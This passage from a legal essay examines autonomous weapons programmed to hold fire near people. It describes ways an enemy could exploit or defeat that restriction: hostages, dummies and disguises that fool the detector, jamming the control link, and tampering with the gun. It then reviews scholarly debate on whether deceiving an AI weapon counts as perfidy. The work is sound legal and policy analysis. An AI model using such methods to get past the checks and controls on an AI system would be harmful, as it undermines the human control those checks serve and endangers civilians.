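| One civilian the enemy forced to stand there | Counts as expected harm, but the attack can be lawful | Holds fire |
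| 300 such civilians | Attack probably excessive and so illegal | Holds fire |
| One volunteer | Disputed | Holds fire |
| The launcher's own crew | Lawful targets | Holds fire |

The veto greatly reduces the number of hostages a commander needs for shielding. Under the law, one hostage might not protect a valuable launcher, so a commander who wants reliable protection needs many. With the veto, one hostage per launcher is enough, provided that the detector finds the hostage.

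A commander can shield a launcher from a weapon that is forbidden to harm people without taking a hostage, because he can leave one of his own soldiers beside it. The soldier's presence gives the launcher no legal protection, and the commander breaks no law by keeping a crew beside its weapon. A designer could close this loophole by making the veto ignore soldiers, but the software would then have to tell soldiers from civilians, and the ban on harming anyone was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

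The veto also protects the launcher only from weapons that have a veto. If it keeps blocking an autonomous weapon's strike, the army can fire artillery instead, after a person has weighed the harm. That review is better for a hostage than none, but it may not save him. His captors may also trust the veto too much and chain him behind a low wall that hides his legs from the detector.

### Walking up to the gun

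Suppose an autonomous gun guards a road against vehicles. An enemy soldier walks up to it in full uniform, carrying a hacksaw. The detector correctly identifies him as a person, so the gun may not shoot him. If it has a strict veto, it also may not shoot at the vehicles behind him while he is in the danger area.

In a 2024 article for the Lieber Institute, Kwik imagines soldiers whose patterned uniforms hide them from an autonomous tank, so that they can "simply stroll up to the tank and destroy or capture it". If the tank were forbidden to shoot people, soldiers could do the same without the patterns.

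Anti-tank mines have the same weakness, which is why armies protect them with anti-personnel mines and anti-handling devices. An autonomous gun that fired at anyone who touched it would do the same job, but a person would trigger it, which the ICRC's clause forbids.

The prohibition binds only the weapon, so the owner can post soldiers to guard it, and the law allows them to shoot an enemy saboteur. But then the gun hasn't replaced the soldiers, and they may have to stay in the place it was meant to keep them out of. A fence or a hard-to-reach position may be enough to stop a casual visitor.

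To protect his machines, Canning suggested armour, spare components spread throughout them, self-repairing materials, and a system that shoots down incoming rockets. These all fit a rule against targeting people, because none of them involves aiming at anyone, but they help much less against someone who has tools and half an hour undisturbed with the machine.

His loudspeaker and heat beam are more useful here. A warning would probably send away a shepherd or a curious child, and a painful beam might stop someone who ignores it, most likely without killing him. But the beam would hurt anyone who came too close, including people who can't hear or understand the warning. Under the ICRC's clause, the owner would also have to explain why a beam that a person triggers isn't an autonomous weapon against people. Neither device works on an intruder the detector misses.

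Remote human control is the best answer when it is available. The gun alerts an operator that someone is approaching, and the operator looks through its camera. If he sees a soldier with a hacksaw, he may lawfully shoot. The same operator could check the disguised trucks. In the example, he would have to look at about 222 held shots instead of 67, which is a lot of work, but the owner would not have to loosen the veto.

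The radio link is the weak point, as it was in Canning's plan, so the designers have to decide what the gun does if a saboteur jams the link. If the gun keeps to the prohibition, the saboteur can proceed. If it starts shooting people on its own, the enemy can remove the prohibition by jamming the link. A second link or a buried cable makes losing contact less likely, but the designers still have to decide what the gun does if that happens.

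The gun could also disable itself when someone opens the casing, erasing its software and locking its firing mechanism so that the enemy can't study it or turn it on its owner. But an enemy who only wants the gun to stop firing can then achieve that by opening the casing. An animal rubbing against the casing may also trigger the shutdown.

Using an explosive charge to destroy the gun would be worse, because the charge would kill or injure whoever opened the gun, possibly a child, and would in effect be an anti-handling device.

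Using many small, cheap machines would make each loss easier to bear. If one stops responding, another can report it, and the owner can send people to find out why. This is a reasonable way to run sensors, but an army will be less willing to lose guns one at a time to anyone who walks up to them.

### When tricking a weapon is lawful

An enemy soldier can legally carry out any of this sabotage openly and in uniform, because he deceives nobody. Whether he can legally do it in disguise is a harder question.

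Additional Protocol I of 1977, one of the main treaties on the law of war, permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, but forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Price (2020), an article about cyber warfare, explains that perfidy means inviting an adversary to trust that the law protects someone, with the intent to betray that trust. The classic case is pretending to surrender and then shooting. Misusing some protective signs, such as a red cross or a flag of truce, is illegal even if nobody gets hurt.

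Kwik regards most countermeasures against military AI as lawful ruses, and a dummy beside a truck seems to be one. A dummy that looks like a soldier doesn't suggest legal protection, because soldiers are lawful targets. The weapon holds fire because its owner chose that restriction, and the law protects confidence in legal rules, not in the owner's programming. A treaty could change this by requiring autonomous weapons to hold fire near any person, since a dummy soldier would then be imitating something that the law protects. The ICRC's clause wouldn't have this effect, because it bans weapons triggered by people but doesn't require weapons to hold fire when bystanders are near.

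Dummies dressed as civilians are less clearly harmless. Kwik asks whether an enemy who makes a weapon register dozens of imaginary civilians on a roof is illegally using human shields. His first instinct is that this isn't illegal shielding, because no real civilian is in danger. He compares it to spreading a false report that people live next to an arms depot, but accepts that it could be argued either way. The invented figures above give some support to the other side, since false civilians can lead the weapon's owner to loosen the veto and stop sparing real ones. But that harm is indirect and results from the owner's decision.

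Perfidy also requires that the trick be used to kill, injure or capture someone. Price notes that nobody can kill or injure an object, and that lawyers speak of "seizing" one, not capturing it. So a soldier has probably not broken this rule if he raises his hands to get past a gun whose software recognises surrender, then saws through its cables. If his comrades then kill the soldiers behind the gun, lawyers would have to decide whether his pretence was a close enough cause of the deaths.

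### Can a machine have confidence?

Suppose attackers trick an autonomous gun into classifying them as civilians, then walk past it and kill the garrison. Deceiving a human sentry this way would be perfidy. Whether deceiving the gun is also perfidy depends on the treaty's wording, which refers to inviting an adversary's "confidence" and leading "him to believe" something.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, describes a similar case that divided its experts. An enemy sends a false software update to someone's pacemaker, which accepts it as coming from the manufacturer and later malfunctions, killing him. According to Price, most experts thought this was perfidy, while a minority replied that confidence "presupposes human involvement".

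Price sides with the minority. He argues that an adversary is a person or a group of people, and that computers process information without believing anything. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime requires the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". He also thinks other rules already do enough, such as the ban on misusing emblems and the rules that protect civilians and hospitals. This second argument is weaker for the garrison, because civilians have no emblem for the attackers to misuse.

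Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, reached much the same conclusion about belief. She discussed an example by William Boothby, a former legal adviser to the Royal Air Force, in which a weapon holds fire for a white flag and an enemy abuses this to attack people. She argued that perfidy requires someone who can trust, and that a machine can't, though she recognized that this might leave a gap. Kwik also preferred the view that machines can't be fooled, because "they are just executing their programming".

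Both then argued the opposite, with Samuel White, in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). They describe a robot convoy that transmits medical codes, so the enemy's software classifies it as protected and withholds fire. The convoy then releases drones that kill people. They argue that the software has relied on the signal in the sense that matters, because it held its fire to respect a legal protection. In their view, a machine that stands in for a human decision should count as part of that decision.

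Their main reason is that if such tricks were lawful, the armies whose machines most reliably respected protective signals would be the easiest to attack, so they would have a motive to make their machines ignore those signals. White, Kwik and Velenczei call this a "compliance paradox". They add that an army can copy a successful trick across a whole fleet, whereas perfidy by humans needs a willing person each time.

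Price's reading fits the rule's wording better, and a criminal court would have good reason to follow it, since courts shouldn't stretch a crime to cover a new case. But White, Kwik and Velenczei explain the rule's purpose better. Price's reading also has the odd result that attackers commit perfidy if they deceive an operator who approves each shot, while the same trick with the same deaths may be lawful if the owner has removed the operator.

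Kwik raises a problem that neither reading removes. The attackers may know that a pattern makes the gun hold fire but not know why. If the software classifies them as civilians, they have feigned protected status, but if it classifies them as trees, they are wearing camouflage. They can't see the classification, so it is hard to prove that they intended to abuse the law's protection.

A trick can also redirect the weapon's fire. Kwik recounts that in the Second World War Britain fed Germany false intelligence reports, presumably to draw bombs away from military targets, which led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. A decoy vehicle on a road could similarly misdirect a weapon that targets trucks. Kwik argues that the deceiver becomes an attacker if he can foresee that the trick will cause injury or damage. He would then have to take precautions and assess whether the harm to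 civilians would be excessive.

Boothby is more cautious in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). He finds it hard to call someone an attacker for deflecting a weapon without choosing a new target for it. He sees a strong case that someone who takes complete control of the weapon and uses it to cause harm has become the attacker. He leaves the cases in between open.

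By either account, a man who puts a dummy beside his truck isn't attacking anyone, as long as the weapon only holds its fire. Kwik argues that the weapon's owner must keep checking whether it is reliable enough to use, even when the enemy has broken the law. An owner who responds to disguises by loosening the veto therefore can't put all the blame for the resulting deaths on the people who made the dummies.
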